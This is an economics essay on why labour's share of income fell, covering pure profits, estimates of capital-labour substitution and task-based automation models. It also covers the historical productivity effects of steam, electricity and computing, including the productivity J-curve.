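A firm with little competition can charge more than its costs, and the excess, called pure profit, is neither a wage nor a payment for the use of capital. Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) tries to separate pure profit from payments for capital by estimating what American companies would have had to pay for their capital, given interest rates, depreciation and changes in its price. It finds that the shares of output going to labour and to these capital costs had both fallen since the 1980s, so the share going to pure profit had risen by more than labour's share had fallen.

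The method is sensitive to the interest rate. Karabarbounis and Neiman pointed out that it implies even higher pure profits in the 1960s and 1970s, when real interest rates were also low. That is hard to reconcile with a steady weakening of competition.

Research on individual firms is broadly consistent with Barkai's findings. David Autor and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), found that labour's share hardly changed at the typical American firm. Labour's overall share fell because sales shifted to very large firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages. These firms may have shut out competitors, or they may be more productive. If they are more productive, technology could still be the underlying cause, provided that software helps large firms more than small ones.

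Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2018), in *The Productivity Slowdown and the Declining Labor Share*, suggest that slow growth may have raised capital's share. In their model, slower productivity growth leads people to stay in education longer, and because educated workers and capital complement each other, income shifts towards capital. They calculate that a slowdown of one percentage point in the growth of income per person could explain between half and all of the decline in labor's share of American income. If they are right, a rising capital share is a sign of slow growth, whereas in Nordhaus's model it is a sign of accelerating growth.

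| Explanation | What it is meant to explain | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper investment goods | Labour's share of corporate income worldwide since 1975 | About half |
| Information capital | Labour's share in the United States, 1967–2013 | About half |
| Housing | Capital's net share since 1948 | All |
| Accounting for software and research | Labour's share in the United States | All |
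| Income of the self-employed | The published American labour share | About a third |
| Pure profits | Labour's share in American companies since the 1980s | More than all |
| Slower growth | Labour's share in the United States | Half to all |

These estimates add up to several times the decline. Some measure different things, such as gross and net income, or companies and the whole economy. Others describe the same income under different names. A large software company's high profits may be counted as a return on information capital in one study and as market power in another. Information capital probably contributed to the decline, but the estimate that it accounts for half is closer to an upper limit than to a settled figure.

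### What a rising share can show

Nordhaus's test cannot separate the return on machines from monopoly profit, since both count as capital income. A small change in profit margins would therefore be enough to make its result misleading. Suppose that firms charge what their products cost to make, and that labour receives 63% of the total. If they then raise prices to 10.5% above cost, without changing how they produce or replacing any workers with machines, labour's share falls to 57%. That drop is as large as the entire American decline from 1967 to 2013.

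The same problem affects Eden and Gaggl's division of capital income. They allocate all income that labour does not receive among the kinds of capital, at one common rate of return. An increase in pure profits would raise that rate, and most of the extra income would be counted as income from structures, the largest part of the capital stock. Some of the income that structures appear to have gained after 2001 may therefore be profit from market power.

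Investment and returns on capital help to tell the possible causes apart. If firms are replacing workers with cheaper machines, they should be buying a lot of machines, and their capital costs should rise relative to their wage bill. If capital is scarce, as in Allen's Britain, its return should be rising. If firms are gaining market power, profits should rise without much additional investment. After 2000, American companies earned high profits and invested little. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon's *Investmentless Growth* (2017) found that investment was weak even relative to companies' profitability and market value, and linked much of the shortfall to declining competition and to changes in how shareholders run firms. Capital's share rose fastest in these years, when weak investment makes it hardest to argue that machines were replacing workers.

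## Why cheaper machines did not hand all income to capital

Cheaper machines raise capital's share of income only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above one, and most estimates are below one. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* also points out that capital as a whole has hardly become cheaper relative to output.

Capital still receives more than a third of American income, even though decades of better machines should have pushed its share towards zero if σ is well below one. The most likely explanation is that machines also kept taking over tasks that people used to do, which pushed the share back up.

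### Estimating σ

To estimate σ, economists look at how the split of income between capital and labour changes when wages rise relative to the cost of using capital. The trouble is that technology changes at the same time. The economist Devesh Raval writes the production function with separate terms for the productivity of capital, $A_K$, and of labour, $A_L$. The ratio of the two income shares is then

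$$\ln\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \text{constant} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{w}{r} + (\sigma-1)\ln\frac{A_K}{A_L}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the rental price of a unit of capital as statisticians measure it.

Economists can observe $w/r$ but not $A_K/A_L$. Suppose wages rise by 2% a year relative to the rental price and income shares do not change. If technology favours neither input, σ must be one. But if it makes workers 2% more productive every year, the last two terms cancel and any σ fits the data. This is why Nordhaus's estimates fell on both sides of one.

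Comparing workplaces within one country helps, because national changes in technology affect all of them. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Oberfield and Raval estimated how American manufacturing plants respond to differences in local wages, then allowed for production moving between plants that use more capital and plants that use less. They put σ for manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7. Alwyn Young's *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity* (2025), which models the productivity of each input explicitly, finds 0.4 to 0.5. Bontadini and colleagues estimated 0.54 from changes in input prices and cost shares in nine industries in 12 countries.

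The best-known estimate of σ above one, 1.25, comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman, who compared long-run trends across countries. A worldwide change in technology cannot distort such a comparison, but a country where investment goods got cheaper unusually fast may also have automated unusually fast for other reasons. The estimate would then include the effect of that automation. Karabarbounis and Neiman also inferred the cost of using capital from the price of buying it, which works if interest rates are stable. Glover and Short (2019) used the same data on labour shares and investment prices but allowed for economies that had not yet settled into steady growth. Their estimate is near or below one, too low for cheaper capital to explain labour's falling share.

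In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed the published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for journals' preference for certain results and for weaknesses in method, including reliance on comparisons between countries.

| Estimate | Evidence | σ between capital and labour |
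|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Published estimates, corrected | 0.3 |
| Young | American industries | 0.4–0.5 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Industries in 12 countries | 0.54 |
| Oberfield and Raval | American manufacturing plants | 0.5–0.7 |
| Nordhaus | American business over time | 0.66 or 1.08 |
| Glover and Short | Trends across countries | Near or below 1 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Trends across countries | 1.25 |

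The evidence favours a value below one. But most of these methods measure how firms respond using roughly the technology they already have. Over several decades, high wages also give inventors a reason to build machines for new tasks, and that response could be larger.

### Information capital and other capital

A single σ for all capital averages over types that differ in how easily they replace labor. A warehouse gives workers a place to work, while accounting software may replace some of them. One might therefore expect information capital to have a higher elasticity, and Eden and Gaggl's finding that its share of income rose seems to confirm this.

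Bontadini and colleagues find an elasticity of substitution of only 0.82 between information and communication technology (ICT) and all other inputs, and 0.39 for software alone. In their estimates with several kinds of capital, a 10% fall in the price of ICT raises labour's income by about 4% relative to income from ICT.

The two findings are compatible because Bontadini and colleagues let each input's share drift for reasons other than prices. If firms keep finding new uses for computers, computers can earn a growing share of income even though their falling price by itself reduces that share. A method that didn't allow for this drift would produce a high estimate of the elasticity from the same data.

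The estimates may also be too low. A firm that rents computing through the cloud records the payment as a purchased service, so its measured capital income misses some of the computing it uses. The estimates also exclude the information and communication industry, where the response to prices might be different.

### Better machines and more automation

In the task-based account, production is a set of tasks, each done by a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. Machines and workers can replace each other completely within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a delivery company cannot make up for broken vans by sorting its parcels more carefully.

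Aghion, Jones and Jones used this approach to ask how automation could continue for so long without much change in capital's share. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu distinguish progress that makes machines better at tasks they already do from progress that lets machines take over tasks from people. When σ is below one, the two pull capital's share in opposite directions, which Jones and Liu call a "tug of war".

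In a hypothetical warehouse, machines do all the sorting and workers do all the packing. Each task has three equally important steps. If the elasticity of substitution between steps is 0.5 and one step costs four times as much as another, the firm uses half as much of it as of the other and spends twice as much on it.

| | Cost of a worker's step relative to a machine's | Steps done by machines | Capital's share | Labour's share | Total cost relative to wages |
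|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 times | 3 of 6 | 33% | 67% | 100 |
| Machines get four times cheaper | 16 times | 3 of 6 | 20% | 80% | 69 |
| They also take over one packing step | 16 times | 4 of 6 | 33% | 67% | 44 |

At first, the firm spends $100 on each of the three sorting steps, which machines do, and $200 on each of the three packing steps, which workers do, so capital receives $300 of every $900. When machines get four times cheaper relative to workers, the firm spends four times as much on a worker's step as on a machine's, and capital's share falls to a fifth. Once machines also take over one of the packing steps, they do four steps and workers do two, and capital's share returns to a third, even though machines are much cheaper and do more of the work than at first.

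The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen. In general, when the relative cost of machines falls by $g$% a year, the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks has to grow by $(1-\sigma)g$% a year to keep capital's share constant. If machines get 4% a year cheaper relative to workers and σ is 0.5, that ratio has to grow by 2% a year, which would take it from 3:3 to 4:2 in about 35 years. Capital's share would fall if automation were slower than this and rise if it were faster.

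This also reconciles progress in machines with a theorem of the economist Hirofumi Uzawa. Under the theorem, unless σ is exactly one, an economy can grow steadily with stable income shares only if technical progress acts like an increase in the number of workers. In Jones and Liu's model, all progress takes place in machines, but automation lets the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding workers.

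The two effects need not balance. Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, show that only one form of task technology reconciles automation with constant income shares over the long run. The framework could also fit almost any history after the fact. For example, one could say that automation had the larger effect when American capital's share rose before the 1870s, and that better machines did when it fell during electrification. To test such claims, economists have to measure automation separately from income shares.

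### Weak links

If the warehouse's sorting machines were free, the total cost would fall to 44, no lower than it fell when somewhat cheaper machines took over one packing step. The remaining cost would all be packing, so capital's share would fall to zero and workers would receive all the income of a more productive warehouse.

Tasks that limit output in this way are called weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) connects the idea to the "O-ring" theory of development, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would have been destroyed even if every other part had been perfect.

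Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the most that an economy could gain from perfecting some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a fraction $s$ of all costs, and become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs, σ, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. For an input whose share of output, $s$, is one-third, the gain would be 50% if σ is 0.5, but almost 240% if σ is 0.75. The result is very sensitive to σ, and it assumes that firms do not reorganise their work to rely more on the input that has become free.

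### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to divide up American productivity growth. Output is

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$, $\alpha_i$ its importance, and $\psi_{ki}$ and $\psi_{\ell i}$ the productivity of capital and labour at it. $Z$ covers everything else, such as firms putting resources to better use. Here σ is the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, below most estimates for capital and labour, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

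Firms switch a task to machines when the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. TFP growth is then

$$\text{TFP growth} = b + s_K\,m$$

Here $b$ is the growth in workers' productivity at their tasks plus the growth of $Z$. The other term is capital's share times $m$, which is how much faster machines improve than workers, in percentage points a year.

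In private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. Dividing technical progress between labour and capital, without considering tasks, implies that labour's productivity grew by 2.3% a year and capital's fell by 1.0% a year. Young had found a similar decline. A fall in capital's productivity is strange for a period that included the computer revolution, but automation can explain it by spreading capital over more tasks and concentrating labour on fewer.

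To calculate $b$, Jones and Tonetti subtract the effect of this concentration from the 2.3%. They need to know how quickly automation proceeded and how much labour the newly automated tasks had used. They assume that these tasks had used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still did. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as arithmetic, is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

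No historical series records the share of tasks that machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to produce one. For each sector, the model listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950. Each year since then, about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did became automated. With σ at 0.3,

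$$b \le 2.3 - \frac{1.7}{1-0.3} \approx -0.1 \qquad\qquad m \ge \frac{1.2-(-0.1)}{0.35} \approx 3.7$$

The published figure for $m$, from unrounded data, is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. It is at least 3 points in every sector studied, including 3.2 in agriculture and 9.5 in computers.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%. In their model, automation kept capital's share from collapsing as machines improved.

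The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted elsewhere, perhaps towards making workers more productive, in which case less growth would have been lost.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
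|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, at most | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| $m$, at least | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost without further automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

Automation matters a great deal at every value of σ in the table. But the results are hard to believe with σ at 0.5, because TFP would have fallen without further automation and $b$ is at best −0.9% a year. A $b$ that low means that for seven decades workers got steadily worse at their tasks or the economy used its resources less and less well. This suggests either that σ between tasks is below 0.5 or that ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation.

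The automation rate matters much more. If it was half of ChatGPT's estimate, $b$ could account for nearly all TFP growth, and machines need not have improved noticeably faster than workers. In the 1950 calculation, at most about 0.04 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual growth would then be certain to disappear.

The assumption about which tasks firms automate matters just as much, because the accounts multiply the automation rate by the labour intensity of the newly automated tasks. If those tasks used half as much labour as the average remaining task, the effect would be the same as halving the automation rate. Some automated tasks, such as threshing grain by hand, took a great deal of labour, but firms may also automate small, simple jobs first.

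ChatGPT's estimate may be too high. Its instructions allowed only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, so the list leaves out work that appeared later, much of which people do. Each task also has equal weight, so the result depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the work. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it.

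The numbers have already changed between drafts. In slides from the same month, σ was 0.5 and the loss was 134% of TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a February seminar by Jones and Tonetti, attributed "around half" of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from the March draft, which lowered σ to 0.3.

Another difficulty is that official statistics already count a faster computer as more capital wherever their price indexes adjust for quality, so the 3.6 points should be improvement beyond what those indexes record. The indexes miss a lot, so this is possible, but it is a high rate for a capital stock that consists largely of buildings. The direction of the two forces is better supported than their size, because it follows from tasks being complements and does not depend on ChatGPT.

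### Computing's share of income

Computing is a good test because no other kind of capital has become so much cheaper. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though computers do them almost instantly.

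If σ were above one for computing, computing's share of income should have risen sharply. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, information technology's share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Jones (2025) plots it as a share of GDP, which gives lower levels, between about 2% and 3%, because private business produces only part of GDP. By either measure, computing earns a smaller share of income than it did in 2000, although firms use far more of it.

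Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below one. A falling share is consistent with that, but the fall is much smaller than a σ of 0.3 would produce. If computing became 10% a year cheaper relative to other inputs between 2000 and 2023, then with σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, its share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.9%. The share fell only to 3.0%. For the price decline alone to explain that, σ would have to be about 0.84, close to the 0.82 that Bontadini and colleagues estimate for information and communication technology. If σ is 0.3, new uses for computers must have offset most of the effect of falling prices.

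The series also appears to cover equipment but not software, which has become a larger share of firms' computing spending. Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of software capital, including research on software, has risen sharply in the United States since 2017. Most of the increase in digital capital's share was in industries that produce software. The share rose only modestly in the rest of the economy, although the rise is noticeably larger when payments for cloud services are counted as capital income.

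## Whether productivity growth sped up, and for how long

Productivity growth rose as each technology spread, but the rise came late and usually did not last long. Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, six decades after Watt's patent. Productivity in American factories grew exceptionally fast for one decade, the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. Computing raised American productivity growth for about nine years, from 1995 to 2004. It is less clear how much of each surge came from the new technology, and economic historians disagree most about electricity.

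### Steam's late contribution

Crafts's calculation for factory and mine steam engines in 1870–1910 shows how a technology's small share of the economy limits its effect on productivity. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income. The added horsepower therefore raised output per worker by about 0.09% a year (2.2% of 3.9%).

For improvements in the engines themselves, Crafts used the "social saving", which is the extra cost of getting the same power from the older version. By 1910, a horsepower cost £3.9 a year less than in 1870, at constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds another 0.05% a year. Railways, which Crafts estimated separately, mattered more than stationary engines until 1870:

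| Points added to yearly growth in British output per worker | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The early figures are partly guesses. Crafts assumed that engines did not improve at all in 1800–30 because the evidence was mixed. Real costs in textile mills had if anything risen, while pumping engines in Cornish mines were clearly getting better. But no plausible alternative assumption would make steam's contribution large. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's improved engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

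The figure for 1870–1910 is also uncertain. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, estimate steam's contribution at 0.31 points instead of 0.21. They put it at 0.30 points in 1830–70, so on their estimates it held steady until shortly before the First World War.

British output per worker grew by 0.3% a year in 1800–30 and by 1.1% in 1830–60. In Crafts's estimates, steam contributed 0.26 points a year in the later period, so it explains less than a third of the acceleration. These figures leave out any gains that spilled over to the industries that used steam. If steam had caused all the TFP growth in cotton textiles in 1830–60, it would have contributed another 0.2 points a year, because TFP in cotton grew by about 2% a year and the industry's output was about 10% of GDP. More than half of the growth in output per worker would still have come from something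 else. Crediting steam with all of cotton's TFP growth is also far too generous, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power.

Technology did speed up British growth, but most of the relevant technology was not steam. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) attributes the entire acceleration in output per worker to technological change, including the new machines that embodied it. Crafts and Woltjer report that the modernised industries made up 29% of the economy in 1780–1860 but produced 65% of its TFP growth, with cotton alone producing 26%. New technology hardly changed domestic service, which was a large employer.

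### A motor on every machine

In a factory powered by steam or water, one engine or wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first electric factories kept this arrangement. Jovanovic and Rousseau, drawing on the historian Warren Devine, describe textile mills around 1900 that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts in place.

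The next step was "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Finally, under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, and the factory no longer needed shafts.

Unit drive saved energy, but the larger gains came from changes it allowed in how factories were built and run. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe several. Factories could be light, single-storey structures because walls and ceilings no longer had to support heavy shafting. Managers could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, instead of wherever a shaft ran. A change in one department also no longer meant stopping the whole plant.

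None of this was worth much to a firm with a sound multi-storey mill. Its owners would have had to write off a usable building, so they added motors to what they had. David and Wright think this explains most of the delay before the 1920s. Electricity also had to become cheap and reliable. Regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as large central power stations replaced generators inside factories. In the 1920s, when firms were investing heavily in new plants, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

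Direct measurements of unit drive's effect are rare, but some exist for Japanese cotton spinning. In 1923, equipment for unit drive cost 10–27% more to install than equipment for group drive, not counting the savings on a purpose-built factory. A study with data for 1938 found that switching to unit drive raised output per spindle and cut power use by 7–8%. These gains are useful, but they come from one process in an existing industry and are much smaller than the gains in American manufacturing as a whole.

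### The surge of the 1920s

TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year in 1909–19, then by 5.3% a year in 1919–29. At that later rate, a factory could make about two-thirds more after ten years with the same labour and capital.

David and Wright wanted to know whether a few spectacular industries had produced this result. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which rises everywhere at once, and "mushroom" growth, which pops up in scattered places. The 1920s look like the yeast kind, because TFP growth increased in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the 1910s.

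Factories also needed less capital per unit of output. The capital-output ratio had risen in all 17 major industry groups in 1899–1909, but it fell in 15 of them in the 1920s, and capital's productivity rose most where electrification had gone furthest. One would expect this if electricity let firms do without shafts, belts and heavy walls. The pattern is quite unlike the growth models in which an acceleration comes from adding more and better machines, because a large part of the gain in the 1920s came from getting more output from each machine.

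The 1920s look less extraordinary when we include the years on either side. David and Wright suggest that the First World War delayed investment in unit drive, so some progress that would have come in the 1910s came in the 1920s instead. Manufacturing TFP grew by 2.5% a year over 1909–37, still much faster than the 0.7% a year of 1889–1909. But growth was slightly slower than in Japan, where electrification followed a similar timetable and the acceleration was smoother.

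Manufacturing was also a limited part of the economy. John Kendrick estimated that TFP rose over the decade by 76% in manufacturing, 22% in the whole private economy and 14% in farming.

### How much of it was electricity

David and Wright attribute the surge partly to electricity and partly to the end of mass immigration, which had made labour expensive. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to the general price level, was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. This suited the new factory layouts, because a fast, continuous flow of materials depended on reliable workers.

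Britain offers a partial test of this account. Real wages in manufacturing rose about as fast there as in America between 1913 and 1924, and British factories were nearly as electrified by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% in 1924–37, and the capital-output ratio fell in every industry group. But the acceleration was about a quarter the size of the American one. Electric motors and expensive labour may both have been necessary for a surge like America's, but they evidently were not enough to produce one.

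David and Wright compared industries to isolate electricity's contribution. Those that adopted electric drive faster in the 1920s also had a larger acceleration in TFP. Crafts reports that this relationship implies unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, about half of the acceleration. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added 0.7 points a year to TFP growth in the economy as a whole.

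This correlation may overstate the effect. The industries with the best prospects presumably built the most new factories, and new factories in the 1920s were electric. Some of those industries would have raised their productivity anyway. The estimate has also shrunk with better data. In 2001, Crafts estimated that electricity contributed 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth in 1919–29, including these spillovers. In 2021, Crafts and Woltjer put the contribution at 0.37 points, including 0.23 from spillovers.

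Much of the new data comes from *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017). They added construction, trade, finance and other services that Kendrick had not measured directly, and they took better account of schooling. In 1900, 11% of Americans aged 14 to 17 were enrolled in high school, and by 1938, 68% were. Kendrick's method counted most of the resulting improvement in the workforce as TFP. The correction lowers estimated TFP growth for 1899–1941 from 1.7% to 1.3% a year.

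Bakker and colleagues also tested Robert Gordon's view that a few "great inventions" drove American growth in this period. His list has four groups: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. The industries in these groups produced just under 40% of TFP growth in 1899–1941. The rest came from across the economy, including farming, construction and food processing. An earlier version of the work, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, explicitly rejects a "yeast process" that started with electricity.

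Both sides agree that the gains were widespread but disagree about whether electricity caused them. Bakker and colleagues instead credit an American economy in which new firms and methods could easily displace old ones. That explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on comparisons with Europe, where cartels sheltered many firms. It also does not explain why the surge in manufacturing began in 1919 rather than 1909, which electricity helps to explain. Unit drive probably caused a substantial part of the factory surge, though at most about half, and a much smaller part of growth in the whole economy.

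The economist Alexander Field put the peak later. In 2003, he called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, because TFP kept growing quickly through the Depression. He used Kendrick's data, which understate improvement in the workforce. Bakker and colleagues find that TFP grew 1.86% a year in 1929–41, 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. The gap between the 1930s and the 1950s is small compared with past revisions to these estimates, so the ranking could change again. Either way, the evidence supports Field's broader point that technical progress continued through the Depression. The great inventions contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1899–1909 and just over 0.8 points in 1929–41.

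### Solow's paradox

Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew by 2.7% a year in 1950–74 but by only 1.3% a year in 1974–90, while firms were buying computers in large numbers.

Crafts thinks that the real puzzle is why anyone expected more. Computers contributed more to growth in their first decades than steam or electricity ever had:

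| Contribution to yearly growth in output per hour, in points | From more equipment | From TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, United States, 1919–29, with spillovers | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
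| Electricity, United States, 1929–41 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Computing, United States, 1974–95 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Computing, United States, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Computing, United States, 2004–12 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

These figures are from Crafts and Woltjer, and "computing" includes software and communications equipment. The comparison slightly favours computing, because statisticians adjusted its prices for quality. Crafts estimates that without the adjustments, its contribution would have been almost 0.2 points lower. On the estimates available in 2001, that reduction made computing's contribution before 1995 about the same as electricity's. On the newer, lower estimates for electricity, computing's contribution is still much larger even without the adjustments.

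Slower growth outside computing explains the paradox. In 1974–90, computing contributed about half of the growth in American output per hour, and everything else together contributed only 0.7 percentage points a year. Computers did not start the slowdown, because productivity growth had begun to decline more than a decade before Intel's first microprocessor, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out.

Computing also affected productivity sooner than steam or electricity had. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine and electricity about 40 years after the first power stations, while computing was making a visible difference within two decades. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies and expects AI to affect productivity faster than its predecessors did. Three cases are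 weak evidence of a trend, especially since quite different starting dates could be chosen. The rapid fall in computer prices explains much of the difference by itself, and that fall is not evidence that firms have become quicker at reorganising.

### The revival of 1995–2004

In the late 1990s, the computer age finally appeared in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel, whose method Crafts applied to steam, divided up the growth of output per hour in American businesses outside farming:

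| Contribution, in points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information and communications equipment and software | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More of other kinds of capital | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| TFP in making information technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| TFP elsewhere, with improvements in the workforce | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

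Productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the early and the late 1990s. The two rows for information technology together rose by 0.92 points, which accounts for the entire increase. Firms were buying far more of the equipment, and productivity in the industries that made it was growing much faster. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who used a broader definition of income, found that information technology contributed less each year (1.07 points in 1995–98), but they also found that its contribution had risen sharply.

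The fourth row matters most for judging whether a technology transformed the rest of the economy. If computers had let retailers, banks and manufacturers reorganise as electric motors once did, TFP growth outside the technology industry should have risen sharply. Estimates using data up to 2000 showed a rise that mostly disappeared when they were revised and extended to 2001, a recession year. In the earlier estimates, TFP growth that did not come from making information technology rose from 0.51% a year in 1974–95 to 1.13% in 1996–2000, which many economists attributed to spillovers.

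There may still have been spillovers. Studies of individual firms found that reorganising around computers raised productivity after some years, and the output of banks and other services is hard to measure. But the evidence for a general transformation is weaker than it is for American factories in the 1920s.

After the boom ended, computing contributed 0.64 points a year in 2004–12, less than half as much as during the boom and less than in 1974–95. Jovanovic and Rousseau had predicted in 2005 that growth would pick up over the next several decades, as it had later in the electrification era, while Gordon had argued that computing did not match electricity. Gordon was closer to the truth for at least the first decade after that forecast.

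Computing added about 0.7 percentage points a year more to productivity growth in 1995–2004 than it had before. After nine years, output per hour was about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then slowed again. This pattern is roughly what a one-time gain would produce.

### The productivity J-curve

Some economists think that official statistics distort the timing of productivity gains from new technologies. When a firm adopts a new technology, it must also redesign jobs, retrain people and rewrite its procedures. This work is an investment because its benefits last for years, but statisticians mostly do not count it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are doing the work and too high once they stop and benefit from it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips before it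 rises.

Suppose a firm's workers put in 100 hours a year and produce 100 units of goods. For three years, they spend 10 of those hours each year redesigning the work. The redesign is worth 30 units in total, and from the fourth year it returns 20%, or 6 units a year.

| Year | Hours making goods | Hours redesigning work | Measured output | Output including the redesign | Measured growth in output per hour |
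|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | −10% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 106 | 106 | +18% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 0% |

If the redesign is counted as both output and capital, the firm's true TFP never changed. Its output never fell and rose only once, by 6%, and those 6 units were just the return on an investment of 30. A statistician would nevertheless record a slump, two flat years and then a surge of 18%.

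Unmeasured investment distorts measured growth only when the amount of that investment changes. In years 2 and 3, the firm still spends a tenth of its time on redesign, but measured growth is correct because the amount is the same as the year before. This limits how much growth the J-curve can hide in the economy as a whole. Hiding one percentage point of growth a year for a decade would require unmeasured investment to rise by an amount equal to about 10% of output. For comparison, all the computers, software and communications equipment in American business earned 6.3% of income at the height of the boom.

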